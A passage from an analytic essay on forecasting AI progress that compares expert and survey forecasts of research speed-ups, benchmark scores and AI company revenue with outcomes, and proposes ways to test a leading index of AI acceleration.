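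Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had also not expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Earlier in the year, though, Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) that he had expected progress in 2026 to be slightly slower than in 2025 but now expected it to be faster. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. The company's figure was closer than the outsiders' forecasts, which favours including company data in an index.

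Larger panels have forecast benchmark results well and effects outside benchmarks less well. Epoch AI examined forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people surveyed by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
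| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The benchmark forecasts were impressive, given that the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% when the survey opened to 24% after OpenAI announced o3. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. But Epoch AI points out that many respondents assumed revenue would grow two to three times a year, which would have produced at most $19.2 billion even from the correct figure of $6.4 billion. These respondents extended the old growth rate just as combined growth was speeding up, which is the mistake a leading index is supposed to prevent.

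The panel also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for cybersecurity (60%), chemical, biological and nuclear threats (30%) and model autonomy (65%). OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts have a quadratic score of 0.52, where lower is better, slightly worse than the 0.50 for answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge the panel's skill, and its members were mostly junior and came largely through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts.

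Forecasters also have trouble turning indicators into dates. In the November update, Lifland and colleagues estimated when AI could replace all of a company's human researchers. Extending the trend in staff's reported productivity gains gave mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's automation ratings gave late 2027. Their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. The dates differ by more than a year, even though all three methods depend heavily on evidence from one company.

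A fair test would compare the quadratic scores of the index and a fixed panel of forecasters on the same question, such as the probability of a research speed-up within two years, with both forecasts made on the same day each quarter. Accelerations are so rare that this would take many years. A quicker test is to show the index to a random half of the panel and then ask everyone to forecast figures due in the next few months, such as the highest ECI score or quarterly chip sales. If the index contains useful information that the forecasters lacked, those who saw it should make smaller errors.
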